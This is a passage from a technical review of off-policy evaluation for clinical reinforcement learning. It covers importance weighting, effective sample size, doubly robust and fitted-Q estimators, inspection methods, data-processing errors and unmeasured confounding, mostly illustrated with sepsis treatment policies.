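If analysts choose a policy or an estimation method after seeing the scores, a policy can look good by chance. Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, replicated the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. The procedure learns 500 policies, each from a different split of the patients into training and test sets, and keeps the one with the best test score. If all 500 were equally good and each score had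 an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the selected policy would look about 15 points better than it is. The actual errors are correlated because the splits share patients, so the inflation is probably smaller. Trying three estimation methods and reporting only the best result has a similar effect.

The scoring method also limits which policies researchers can score. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that researchers should check what the records cover before they optimise a policy, instead of mentioning gaps afterwards as a limitation. This matters especially for readable policies, because a small tree usually assigns a single dose to each leaf, which can leave very few patients whose treatment matches the policy closely enough to evaluate it. A research plan should therefore fix the evaluation patients, the model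 of physicians' behaviour, the estimator, the smallest acceptable sample and the baselines, including at least one policy known to be bad.

### Reweighting the recorded trajectories

Importance sampling gives more weight to the recorded trajectories that the target policy would have made more likely. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),$$

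where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Under the behaviour policy, only the factors $\pi(a_t|s_t)$ change. Dividing one probability by the other therefore cancels $d_0$ and every $T$, which leaves the importance weight

$$w = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Nobody needs to know how patients respond to treatment in order to compute it. If $G$ is the return, then

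$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[wG] = \sum_\tau p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = V(\pi),$$

so the average of $w_iG_i$ over the recorded trajectories is an unbiased estimate of the target policy's value. This requires overlap, meaning that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy might take in the same state. It also requires that there be no unmeasured confounders, which nobody can verify from the records alone.

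Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The division introduces some bias but usually reduces variance a great deal. It also keeps the estimate between the lowest and highest recorded returns, whereas the ordinary average can give an estimated survival rate above 100%.

The effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting. Suppose the returns have variance $\sigma^2$ and do not depend on the weights. The weighted average then has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, while a plain average of $m$ returns has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives

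$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Four trajectories with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 are worth 169/103, or about 1.6 equally weighted ones.

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) evaluated sepsis policies on 2,297 test trajectories of up to six 4-hour steps. If every trajectory had six steps and a deterministic target policy always picked an action that clinicians choose half the time, the clinicians would agree with the policy at every step in $0.5^6 = 1/64$ of trajectories, or about 36. A single disagreement makes a trajectory's weight zero, so only these 36 would count, each with a weight of 64. Because their weights are equal, the effective sample size would also be about 36. With 80% agreement at each step, about 602 trajectories would count.

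The table extends the calculation. The margins are rough 95% intervals for a survival rate near 86%, which corresponds to the clinicians' average return in these data. In the last column there are still 2,297 trajectories, but each has 18 steps, the length of a full record in the first section.

| Agreement at each step | Matches over 6 steps | Weight of each match | Margin on survival | Matches over 18 steps |
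|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 1,372 | too few to say | almost none |
| 50% | 36 | 64 | ±11 points | 0.01 |
| 80% | 602 | 3.8 | ±3 points | 41 |
| 95% | 1,688 | 1.4 | ±2 points | 912 |

Real agreement varies between patients, so the weights differ and the effective sample size falls below the number of matches. Even a policy that always followed the clinicians' most common choice had an average effective sample size of only 64 in this dataset, about what 55% agreement at each step would give. The steep loss over longer records fits the broader comparison of estimators in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019), which found that trajectory length was the main cause of poor performance.

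One remedy is per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the importance weight accumulated up to its own step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives this method from the fact that later actions cannot affect an earlier reward. It changes nothing in the sepsis task, because the only reward comes at the end. In *Reward-Shaping Control Variates for Off-Policy Evaluation Under Sparse Rewards*, Majumdar, Doshi-Velez and Parbhoo address tasks in which most trajectories receive no reward and a few successes dominate the estimate. They add correction terms built from potential-based shaping rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged. The terms average to zero, so they can reduce variance without adding bias.

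Hospitals do not record how likely physicians were to choose each treatment, so researchers must estimate these probabilities, $\pi_b$, from the same kind of data. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) reports lower error with estimated probabilities than with the true ones. If physicians would choose a dose half the time but by chance chose it in 60% of the records, using 60% in the weights corrects for the excess. However, the supporting theory assumes that the model can represent the physicians' actual behaviour, and a poor summary of the patient's history can inflate the weights.

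### Estimating values directly

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) does without weights. It resembles Q-learning, except that the target policy's own action replaces the maximum over next actions. Each round fits a regression to the targets

$$r + \gamma\,\hat Q_{k-1}(s',\pi(s')),$$

starting from $\hat Q_0 = 0$. After enough rounds to cover the longest trajectory, the policy's estimated value is the average of $\hat Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))$ over the starting states. FQE can combine the first day of one patient's stay with the second day of another's if the two were in similar states in between, so it doesn't need any patient to match the policy throughout. In return, it assumes that the recorded state is enough to predict what comes next and that the regression can represent the true Q-function. If no physician took the policy's action in states like $s'$, the regression has to extrapolate.

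*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) also covers model-based estimators, which fit transition probabilities and rewards from the logged data and then run the target policy in the fitted model. They require the model to be accurate in the states this policy would reach, and small errors can accumulate over many simulated steps. ICU-Sepsis is such a model, so its survival rates are only estimates for real patients.

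Doubly robust estimators start from a value model and use weights to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac1n\sum_i\Big[\hat V(s_0^i) + \sum_t \gamma^t w_{0:t}^i\big(r_t^i + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}^i) - \hat Q(s_t^i,a_t^i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $w_{0:t}$ is the weight accumulated up to step $t$, and $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the target policy's actions. The inner bracket is the model's error on one recorded step. These errors cancel out if the model is right on average; otherwise, the weighted errors move the estimate back towards the true value. According to *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), the estimate is unbiased if either the behaviour probabilities are exact or the value model is unbiased. For single decisions, *CANDOR* (2024) adds that the value model must come from separate data.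 Hospital records rarely satisfy either of the first two conditions exactly, and the correction is still noisy when overlap is poor.

A value of 74 also means little to a physician. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, converts doubly robust estimates into mortality rates using a curve that relates estimated values to outcomes under the clinicians' own policy. The mortality rates are easier to interpret but no more reliable, because any error in the new policy's estimated value carries over to them.

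Zhao recommends reporting results from several estimators, along with the effective sample size, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. Agreement between estimators is only partly reassuring, because they all use the same records and variables.

### Finding the records behind an estimate

The first method for making an evaluation inspectable looks for individual records that have too much effect on it. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, define the influence of a transition, meaning one recorded step, as the change in the estimated value when they remove that step:

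$$\tilde I_j = \frac{|\hat v_{-j} - \hat v|}{|\hat v|}.$$

They use a form of FQE that estimates each Q-value by averaging over nearby recorded states with the same action. They derive an exact formula for the influence in this form, so they don't have to repeat the evaluation for every transition. In their experiments, they flag any transition with an influence above 5%.

If no transition's influence exceeds the threshold, the estimate passes this check. Otherwise, a domain expert judges whether the flagged transitions are typical. But if a flagged transition leads to a state where no similar patient received the policy's next action, the researchers skip the expert and declare the policy impossible to evaluate. Often every step in an unusual sequence has high influence, so they show the expert only one step from it.

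They tested this on a cancer simulator with a policy that gives chemotherapy for 15 months and then stops. The policy that generated the data acted at random 30% of the time and otherwise followed the same plan. With ample data, the method flagged nothing and the value estimate was off by less than 1%. With less data, the error was 38%, and the method found an influential sequence that ended without suitable neighbours. In two further cases with random variation between patients, an expert would have had to judge the flagged transitions. They were typical in one case, where the error was 8%, and extreme outliers in the other, where it was 23%.

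The team then examined treatment for dangerously low blood pressure in MIMIC-III. The evaluation data contained 346 stays and 6,863 transitions, and the target policy was to take the most common action among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours. The method flagged six transitions. One, with an influence of 29%, showed a sharp fall in blood pressure that nobody had treated. An intensive-care physician saw that the patient was alert and otherwise stable, and concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief, harmless drop. In another, treatment seemed to come one step late, which the physician attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the team corrected these records, neither transition had high influence.

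One reading out of thousands could account for 29% of an estimate, and an average effective sample size would not have identified it. But the procedure removes one transition at a time, so it can't reveal an error that affects thousands of records in the same way. Different estimators also have different influential records, so finding no problem records for FQE doesn't rule them out for importance sampling. Correcting only the flagged records could bias the result, so it would be safer to turn the physician's diagnosis into a rule, such as a test for isolated pressure readings, and apply it to the whole dataset.

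### Describing the gaps through former patients

Importance weights can't reveal which treatments are missing from the records, because a treatment nobody gave has no trajectory to weight. Matsson and Johansson make these gaps visible by estimating the behaviour policy from prototypes, which are partial histories of real patients.

A neural network converts each history $h$ into a list of numbers, $e(h)$. The model measures the similarity between a new history and prototype $j$ as $\exp(-\|z_j-e(h)\|^2)$, where $z_j$ is the prototype's converted form. It predicts the physicians' action probabilities from these similarities. During training, the algorithm regularly replaces each prototype with the closest real history, so a physician can look up the chart. The main experiment uses ten prototypes, and at most two contribute to any prediction.

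On the MIMIC-III sepsis data, weighted importance sampling suggested that the AI Clinician was better than the physicians, and that giving no one fluids or vasopressors was better still. The prototypes help explain this absurd result. Prototype 3 is a patient whom physicians treated aggressively, probably because of severe sepsis. Physicians almost never leave such patients untreated, so the evaluation of the zero-drug policy excludes most of them. The patients who remain are healthier, and their survival makes the policy look good.

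The prototypes also show where the AI Clinician lacks support in the data. For patients like prototype 7, who are relatively healthy, it recommends fluids that physicians seldom give, so the few who received them get large weights. For prototypes 6 and 9, it sometimes recommends moderate fluids with a low vasopressor dose, a combination that never appears for such patients. A researcher can divide the estimated value among the prototypes. At the first time step, patients like prototype 9 seemed to do better under the AI Clinician than under physicians, but two steps later they seemed to do worse.

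The prototype models are more readable than ordinary networks but were modestly less accurate. The prototype model that used the full history predicted 57% of the physicians' actions correctly, compared with 62% for an ordinary recurrent network and 38% for logistic regression. Matsson and Johansson also measured the error in value estimates in a sepsis simulator with 15-step trajectories and a final reward of +1 or -1. The average error was 0.40 with an ordinary network and 0.46 with a ten-prototype model. On this scale, those errors equal 20 and 23 percentage points of survival, and even the smaller one is too large for any clinical decision.

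Once researchers have found a gap, they can ask experts what would probably have happened under the missing treatment. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) adds such judgements to importance sampling. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues warn in the published version of *CANDOR* (2026) that imperfect judgements can make estimates worse, and they use a doubly robust method to limit the damage. Researchers should report how much an estimate depends on these judgements, because it is no longer based on recorded outcomes alone.

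### Reweighting by concepts

Another way to increase overlap is to describe patients more coarsely. Majumdar, Teversham and Parbhoo (2024), in *Concept-Driven Off Policy Evaluation*, replace the state $s_t$ in each importance ratio with a human-readable concept $c_t$:

$$w^c = \prod_t \frac{\pi^c(a_t|c_t)}{\pi_b^c(a_t|c_t)}.$$

A concept might be "viral load above the threshold" instead of the exact viral load. Each concept covers more patients than an exact state, so very small behaviour probabilities and the enormous weights they produce become less common.

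In a simulated grid with wind, Majumdar and colleagues defined 25 concepts from the distance to the target and the wind. The mean squared error fell by a factor of 10 to 100, although bias rose slightly. They then studied MIMIC-III patients with low blood pressure, with a target policy that used vasopressors 10% more aggressively. The concept was a list of 15 measurements, such as lactate and urine output, each divided into ten levels. The variance fell by about a factor of ten.

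Variance was the only measure available on the hospital data because the policy's true value is unknown, so the concept-based estimate may or may not have been more accurate. Suppose severe and mild cases are equally common, and physicians give a drug to 10% of the severe cases and 50% of the mild ones. With the drug, 60% of severe cases and 90% of mild cases survive, so a policy that treats everyone would have a survival rate of 75%. Weights that distinguish the two groups recover this figure, with an effective sample size of about 167 per 1,000 patients. A concept that merges the groups raises the effective sample size to 300, but the estimate becomes 85%, because most of the treated patients were mild cases.

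The paper proves that concept-based estimates are unbiased under an assumption it calls completeness. As printed, this assumption requires the target policy to give some probability to every action that the behaviour policy takes. The usual overlap condition instead requires the behaviour policy to give some probability to every action that the target policy takes. A decision tree that assigns one dose to each leaf would violate completeness, so the proof does not cover the most common kind of readable policy.

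Readable concepts at least let a physician catch mistakes. In one example, Majumdar and colleagues interpret very low creatinine as a sign of acute kidney injury, when a rise in creatinine indicates it. They also propose learning concepts automatically, with low variance as one aim. Aiming for low variance alone is risky because merging unlike patients can also reduce variance, as the drug example shows.

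### When to distrust an estimate

A missing or very small effective sample size is a reason to doubt a result. With an effective sample size of 100, the margin of error on a survival rate near 86% is still about ±7 percentage points, while the whole gap between clinicians and the best possible policy in ICU-Sepsis is 10 points. Definitions of the term also differ. Majumdar and colleagues use it for a ratio of variances, which they can calculate only when they know the policy's true behaviour, so their figures are not comparable with those from the formula above.

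A high score for a clearly bad policy is just as serious a problem. In the data of Matsson, Litman and Johansson, random dosing received an average score of 97.9 out of 100, with an effective sample size of 1.6. If a scoring procedure ranks random dosing or no treatment above physicians' decisions, a high score from that procedure is not evidence that a learned policy is good.

The average weight provides another check. If overlap holds and the behaviour probabilities are correct, the weights average 1 over many trajectories. An average of 0.4 would suggest that the target policy often chooses treatments the records don't contain. Weighted importance sampling hides this problem because it divides by the sum of the weights, so researchers should report the average separately. The average can be noisy. In the example with 36 expected matches, its standard error is about 0.17, so a value of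 0.8 would not be alarming.

An estimate is also untrustworthy if it depends on a transition that an expert rejects, if switching to another reasonable estimator changes whether the policy scores above or below the clinicians, or if the same patients were used to select and score the policy. A policy can pass all these checks and still have a biased score, because an unmeasured confounder does not appear in the weights, the neighbours or the prototypes.

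## Noise, gaps and unrecorded causes in the data

A hospital database records time-stamped events, such as a blood pressure reading at 9:12 or a new infusion rate at 9:40. Offline algorithms need a table with one row per time step, and building it takes many small decisions. Mistakes at this stage affect both the policy and the data used to evaluate it, so off-policy evaluation rarely catches them. A physician can notice a medically odd rule in a readable policy, but some mistakes produce rules that look sensible.

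### Time bins

When a 4-hour window contains several readings, Raghu and colleagues record their mean or sum. Suppose a patient has blood pressure readings of 55 and 57, receives a vasopressor, and then has readings of 76 and 80. The mean is 67. In the processed data, the physician seems to have given the drug to a patient whose pressure was above 65, and the state used to explain the dose already includes the dose's effect.

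A tree trained on such rows might recommend more vasopressor at higher pressures, which a physician would question at once. It might also split on urine output that came after the treatment. But if the fault only moves a threshold from 60 to 65, nobody is likely to notice, because both numbers are plausible.

Many sepsis studies may have misaligned their data in time, so that information from the future influences predictions about the past, according to an analysis in *npj Digital Medicine* described in Developments Today's *Researchers identify a hidden error in sepsis AI research*. Such misalignment can make a policy look better than it is.

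Researchers can prevent this leak by building each state only from measurements that were available before the first dose in the window. If the time stamps are too coarse for that, they can use the previous window's measurements, refit the tree and compare it with the original. A large change in the splits or the estimated return suggests a leak, although some loss is normal because older measurements are less informative.

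### Missing values and selective testing

Laboratories don't test blood every four hours, so many cells in the table are empty. Filling them with the average gives many patients exactly the same value, and a decision tree may then isolate those patients with two splits, such as lactate above 2.69 and below 2.71. Anyone who knows the average will recognise the pattern. Carrying the last measurement forward leaves no such mark, so a reader can't tell whether "lactate above 4" refers to a sample taken twenty minutes or twenty hours ago.

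Filling in missing values can also change the reward. The intermediate reward used by Raghu and colleagues includes the term $-2\tanh(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the change in lactate, so a fall of 2 mmol/L adds about 1.9 to the reward. If nobody repeats the test and researchers carry the old value forward, the same fall adds nothing, and the policy learns partly from when physicians ordered tests.

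Physicians order many tests only when a patient worries them, so a missing result suggests that they were not worried. If the table has a column for whether anyone measured lactate, a decision tree may learn to withhold vasopressors from untested patients. That rule depends on physicians' choice of whom to test, so it would fail in a hospital that tests everyone on arrival. A reader can see this dependence when the tree uses that column. If researchers instead fill the empty cells with a normal value, the same dependence looks like an ordinary lactate threshold.

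A decision tree does not show which patients researchers excluded from the data. Raghu and colleagues excluded patients who never received intravenous fluid and those whose records were missing at least 8 of the 48 variables. The fluid criterion depends on treatment over the whole record, so the data contain no patient who went without fluid throughout, although many single steps have a fluid dose of zero. Each leaf that recommends no fluid would therefore appear to have support, even though no patient in the data was treated under a policy of never giving fluid.

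### Misrecorded doses

A nurse may enter a dose late, or a drug given in the emergency department may never reach the intensive-care record. Suppose 70 of 100 treated patients survive and 50 of 100 untreated ones do. If 20 typical treated patients are recorded as untreated, the untreated group appears to have 120 people and a 53% survival rate, and the apparent benefit shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 17. If the missing doses went mainly to the sickest patients, the benefit looks larger than it is, because those patients count as untreated.

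Dose bins make such errors hard to see. A pharmacist would notice a recommended dose that was ten times too high, but not if the leaf showed only "vasopressor bin 3". The bins also use the highest rate in each window, so a five-minute spike and a steady four-hour infusion can count as the same action. A tree should show each dose in the drug's own units, along with its duration.

### Delayed effects and sparse rewards

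If a drug takes eight hours to work, its benefit appears two windows later, alongside a different dose. Q-learning can assign the credit correctly if the state includes earlier doses. Otherwise, the later dose gets some of the credit, and a single reward at the end of the stay does little to correct the mistake. A physician might notice if the tree keeps recommending changes to a slow drug before it can act. The error is harder to detect when physicians usually give the drugs together, because recommending either one then looks reasonable.

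The definition of the outcome can also hide a delayed effect. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) studies simulated cancer patients who alternate between treatment and breaks. The learned policy gave them an average of 50.4 months without progression, compared with 29.6 months under AT50, a clinical rule that adapts treatment to PSA, a blood marker of prostate cancer. Under a second definition, the disease progresses only if the tumour grows during treatment, so growth during a break does not count. Withholding treatment whenever permitted then gave 53.79 months, the same as all three learned policies, and AT50 gave 52.60.

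Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that learning had slightly improved on AT50. They would have spotted the faulty definition immediately if they had seen a tree whose rule was to withhold treatment whenever permitted.

### A hidden cause that reverses the advice

An unmeasured confounder is harder to deal with, because processing can't restore a variable that nobody recorded. In the invented example below, physicians treat most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

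| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 40 of 80 survive (50%) | 18 of 20 survive (90%) | 58 of 100 survive (58%) |
| Untreated | 8 of 20 survive (40%) | 68 of 80 survive (85%) | 76 of 100 survive (76%) |

Treatment raises survival by 10 points among severe patients and by 5 among mild ones, so a tree that can split on severity recommends it for both groups. A tree without severity data can use only the last column, where treatment appears to lower survival by 18 points, so it recommends treating no one. If severity is the only relevant difference between the patients, treating everyone would result in 70% survival, and treating no one in 62.5%.

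The checks on importance weights would not reveal a problem. When severity is missing from the data, the physicians seem to treat half of all patients at random. Evaluating a policy of treating everyone therefore gives each treated patient a weight of 2 and each untreated patient a weight of 0. The average weight is 1 and the effective sample size is 100, but the estimated survival rate is 58% instead of 70%.

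Adding a related measurement may not be enough. Suppose lactate is high in 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, whether or not they receive treatment. Among patients with high lactate, 52% of the treated and 63% of the untreated survive. Among those with low lactate, the figures are 70% and 82%. Splitting the tree on lactate is medically sensible, but both leaves still wrongly advise against treatment.

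A physician would object if the tree recommended against a drug with a well-established benefit. But the right doses of fluids and vasopressors in sepsis are disputed, so a physician could mistake the same kind of error there for a new finding.

### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Researchers cannot recover the right answer from the last column alone, but they can calculate how strongly a hidden factor would have to influence treatment to overturn the conclusion. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) extends a model that Rosenbaum developed for a single yes-or-no decision. The model assumes that if two patients have identical records, the hidden factor can make one patient's odds of treatment at most $\Gamma$ times the other's. With $\Gamma = 1$, there is no hidden confounding.

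For one decision and a yes-or-no outcome, the bounds are easy to calculate. Let $q$ be the survival rate that the untreated patients would have had with treatment. Among the treated, 58 survived and 42 died. By Bayes' rule, the odds of survival under treatment can differ between the two groups by at most a factor of $\Gamma$:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{58}{42}\;\le\;\frac{q}{1-q}\;\le\;\Gamma\cdot\frac{58}{42}.$$

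Since each group has 100 patients, the survival rate if everyone were treated is the average of 58% and $q$. The same reasoning gives a range for the survival rate if no one were treated.

| $\Gamma$ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 53–63% | 72–79% |
| 2.3 | 48–67% | 67–82% |
| 4 | 42–71% | 60–84% |
| 16 | 33–77% | 46–87% |

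The two ranges meet at a $\Gamma$ of about 2.3, so a hidden factor of that strength is enough to put the advice against treatment in doubt. In the example, the true $\Gamma$ is 16, because the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones. At 16, both ranges contain the right answer but are too wide to guide the choice.

The uncertainty compounds over many decisions. If the true probability of each recorded action could differ from its estimate by a factor of 1.2, the importance weight of an 18-step trajectory could be wrong by a factor of $1.2^{18}$, or about 27. Namkoong and colleagues show that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, and conclude that confounding at every step almost always makes an evaluation questionable.

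They therefore concentrate on cases in which a hidden factor affects only one decision. Their sepsis example compares two policies that differ in whether they give antibiotics on arrival. The hidden factor could be undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore antibiotics, and can also affect survival. After that first decision, they assume that staff follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. They find the worst-case return by minimising a loss function, and calculate how much confounding would cast doubt on the choice between policies. In simulations of sepsis and of autism treatment, their bounds were narrow enough to be useful, while a simpler bound could guarantee almost nothing even with negligible confounding.

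The one-decision assumption is reasonable for antibiotics on arrival but doubtful for fluids and vasopressors. Physicians adjust those every few hours while looking at the patient, so information missing from the chart could influence all 18 steps. $\Gamma$ can't be determined from the data, so someone has to judge it. One rough guide is to delete a recorded variable, such as lactate, and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. For a tree, researchers could print beside each leaf the value of $\Gamma$ at which its advice becomes doubtful. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) covers learning a policy as well as evaluating one.

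### Criticism of the sepsis policies

The best-known sign of confounding in sepsis policies is a low vasopressor dose for the sickest patients. In Raghu and colleagues' data, physicians seldom used vasopressors except in patients with SOFA scores above 15, and the learned policy departed from their practice for those patients. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of cases and suggested not relying on the policy for such patients. They also acknowledged that factors missing from their 48 variables could be confounders.

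In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) attribute the bias against aggressive treatment to confounding, since the patients who receive the most treatment are also the most likely to die. More records would correct a bias caused by too few cases, but not one caused by confounding. Liu and colleagues reduce the bias with subspace learning. Their system also offers several treatments instead of one, estimates its confidence in them and flags those that were rare in the training data. Zhao sees the same difficulty throughout acute care, where the records only partly capture why the sickest patients are treated differently.

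*Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) explains that the AI Clinician clusters patients by their observable properties. Two patients in the same cluster can still differ in an unrecorded factor that made a physician choose a higher dose for one of them.

Raghu and colleagues supported their policy with a chart of mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses. For patients with medium SOFA scores, mortality was lowest when the two doses matched, but this wasn't true for patients with high scores. However, if the policy recommends low doses and physicians give high doses to sicker patients, mortality will rise with the difference even if the extra drug does no harm.

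The title of a published critique also raises the question of whether the AI Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), which cites the critique, proposes that clinicians inspect individual trajectories during study design. This could catch implausible treatment sequences that are hidden in average scores. A readable policy would help by showing which rule produced each step.

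Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, criticise the inconsistent evaluation metrics, varied task definitions and absence of simple baselines, including supervised ones, in research on reinforcement learning for treatment decisions. In more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, they found that performance varied considerably with the metric and the task definition, and that random policies sometimes scored higher than learned ones. A decision tree distilled from the best-scoring policy in one such comparison may therefore reflect little more than the researchers' choice of metric.

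### Noise and delay in experiments

Noise is a particular problem for trees because the recommended dose changes abruptly at a threshold. If a patient's true blood pressure is 68 and the monitor's errors have a standard deviation of 5, about 27% of readings will fall below 65. A tree that splits at 65 would keep switching between two doses even though the patient hadn't changed.

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, used the realworldrl-suite to test such difficulties separately and together. Two algorithms learned by trial and error on four simulated tasks. Delaying actions or observations by up to 20 steps lowered the return quickly. Delaying the reward had little effect on most tasks until the delay approached 100 steps, but the humanoid robot's performance fell at much shorter delays. At low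 fault levels, sensors that stuck at their last value reduced performance less than sensors that dropped out and sent a default value. This is some evidence for carrying the last measurement forward instead of inserting a standard value.

The combined tests were much harder. The easy version delays actions and observations by 3 steps and rewards by 10, adds mild noise and ten irrelevant inputs, varies the physics slightly, and gives sensors a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out. Performance had stayed close to the best when each of these difficulties was tested alone. The table shows average returns for D4PG, one of the algorithms.

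| Task | No added difficulty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also tried offline learning from logs of the easy version. They used critic-regularised regression (CRR), which imitates recorded actions that a learned value function rates as better than average. CRR made some progress on the four-legged walker but failed on the two-legged walker and the pole. For the humanoid, the policy meant to produce the data was too poor. All these experiments used neural networks. Explainability is the only one of their nine challenges that they did not test, because they saw no simple way to measure it objectively.

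The TriFinger experiments in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) suggest that noise and delay do not explain why policies do worse on real machines. In simulation, the expert that supplied the data lifted a cube in 87% of attempts, and CRR with tuned settings did so in 84%. On the real robots, the expert succeeded in 66% of attempts, while CRR succeeded in 54% with the same tuned settings and 57% with the default ones.

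The simulator already included delays. When Gürtler and colleagues raised its noise to twice the level measured on the real robots, performance fell only slowly. Policies also did not do significantly worse on a robot that had supplied no training data, so differences between individual machines are an unlikely cause. Gürtler and colleagues suspect the cause is the complicated contact between the fingers and the cube, along with bending of the soft fingertips and limbs, but they reached this view by elimination and did not test it directly.

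Forces like these are missing from the data, so there is no noisy column to clean. If a tree fails on the real robot, its rules might still look as sensible as they did in simulation. A better way to find the fault would be to compare predicted next states with the recorded ones, separately for steps with and without contact, but this requires a model of the robot's motion as well as a policy.

### Allowing for delays and lost readings

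One way to handle a delay of $\Delta$ steps is to add every action taken since the last available observation to the state:

$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta}, a_{t-\Delta}, \ldots, a_{t-1}).$$

Adding recent actions to the state restores the Markov property but quickly becomes unwieldy as the delay grows. With the 25 dose pairs of the sepsis task, there are 625 possible sequences of recent actions for a delay of two windows and about 150 billion for a delay of eight.

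In *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization*, Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate the current state from $x_t$ and let the policy act on the estimate. Their method, DT-CORL, trains the estimator and the policy on logs without delays, then runs them with delayed observations. It scored 85.0 on Hopper's medium data with a delay of 8 steps, while CQL without any adjustment scored 4.3. But on HalfCheetah's medium data, DT-CORL's score fell from 47.4 with a delay of 4 steps to 6.4 with a delay of 16.

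Adding the same kind of estimator to IQL worked much less well, scoring 29.3 in the Hopper test. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to IQL's exponential weights, which magnify small errors in the estimated advantages. A tree fitted by advantage-weighted regression could have the same problem, since a few states with wrongly estimated advantages could determine its splits.

DT-CORL assumes that the delay is known and fixed, or at least has a known maximum, and that the training data have no delay. Hospital records often violate the second assumption. A blood test may be recorded under the time the nurse drew the sample, although the physician saw the result an hour later. Researchers need both times to know what information each decision could have used. Estimating the current state also makes the policy harder to read. A decision tree could use estimated blood pressure as an input, but the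 estimator in these experiments has 7.87 million parameters, so a person could follow only the last part of the decision.

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*, replace each lost reading with the last observation and add the number of steps since it arrived. They randomly delete observations from the training data so that the policy learns to rely less on old ones. On Walker2d's expert data, performance barely fell when 80% of observations were missing, while an ordinary version of the network fell close to zero once more than 67% were missing. A decision tree can use the age of a reading directly, for example by requiring a lactate result to be less than six hours old. But Hu and colleagues delete observations independently of the robot's condition, whereas a missing blood test often means that the physician wasn't worried.

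### Refitting on resampled data

A small change in the data can change a tree's splits, so a threshold in the tree may be partly an accident of the sample. To check this, researchers can draw trajectories at random with replacement until they have a dataset of the original size, refit the tree, and repeat this perhaps 200 times. They should draw whole trajectories rather than single steps because the steps in one patient's stay are not independent. If the tree imitates learned Q-values, they also have to relearn those values each time, or the test will miss most of the uncertainty.

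If lactate is the first split in 190 of 200 trees, with thresholds between 3.8 and 4.3, a rule at 4 is reasonably stable. If lactate comes first in 110 trees and bicarbonate in 90, the two variables may contain much the same information. The recommended dose might still be the same across trees for nearly every patient, in which case the policy is stable but the claim that it depends on lactate is not. Researchers should therefore compare recommendations as well as splits. Adding a few columns of random numbers is a further check, since any split on one of them is spurious.

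Resampling assumes that the trajectories are independent and that the sample represents the patients of interest. It measures only the effect of chance, so it can't detect an error shared by all the records. In the severity example, treatment appears 18 points worse, with a standard error of about 6.5 points. About 99.7% of resampled datasets would therefore still lead to advice against treatment, even though treatment helps both groups.

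## Summarising history in features a person can read

Some factors missing from one row of the table are recorded in earlier rows. A physician who raises a vasopressor dose may be reacting to the last three blood pressures, or to a drug that had no effect yesterday. Leaving this history out of the state can confound the analysis just as an unrecorded factor would. Researchers can add it to the state, but each addition gives the reader of the policy more to follow.

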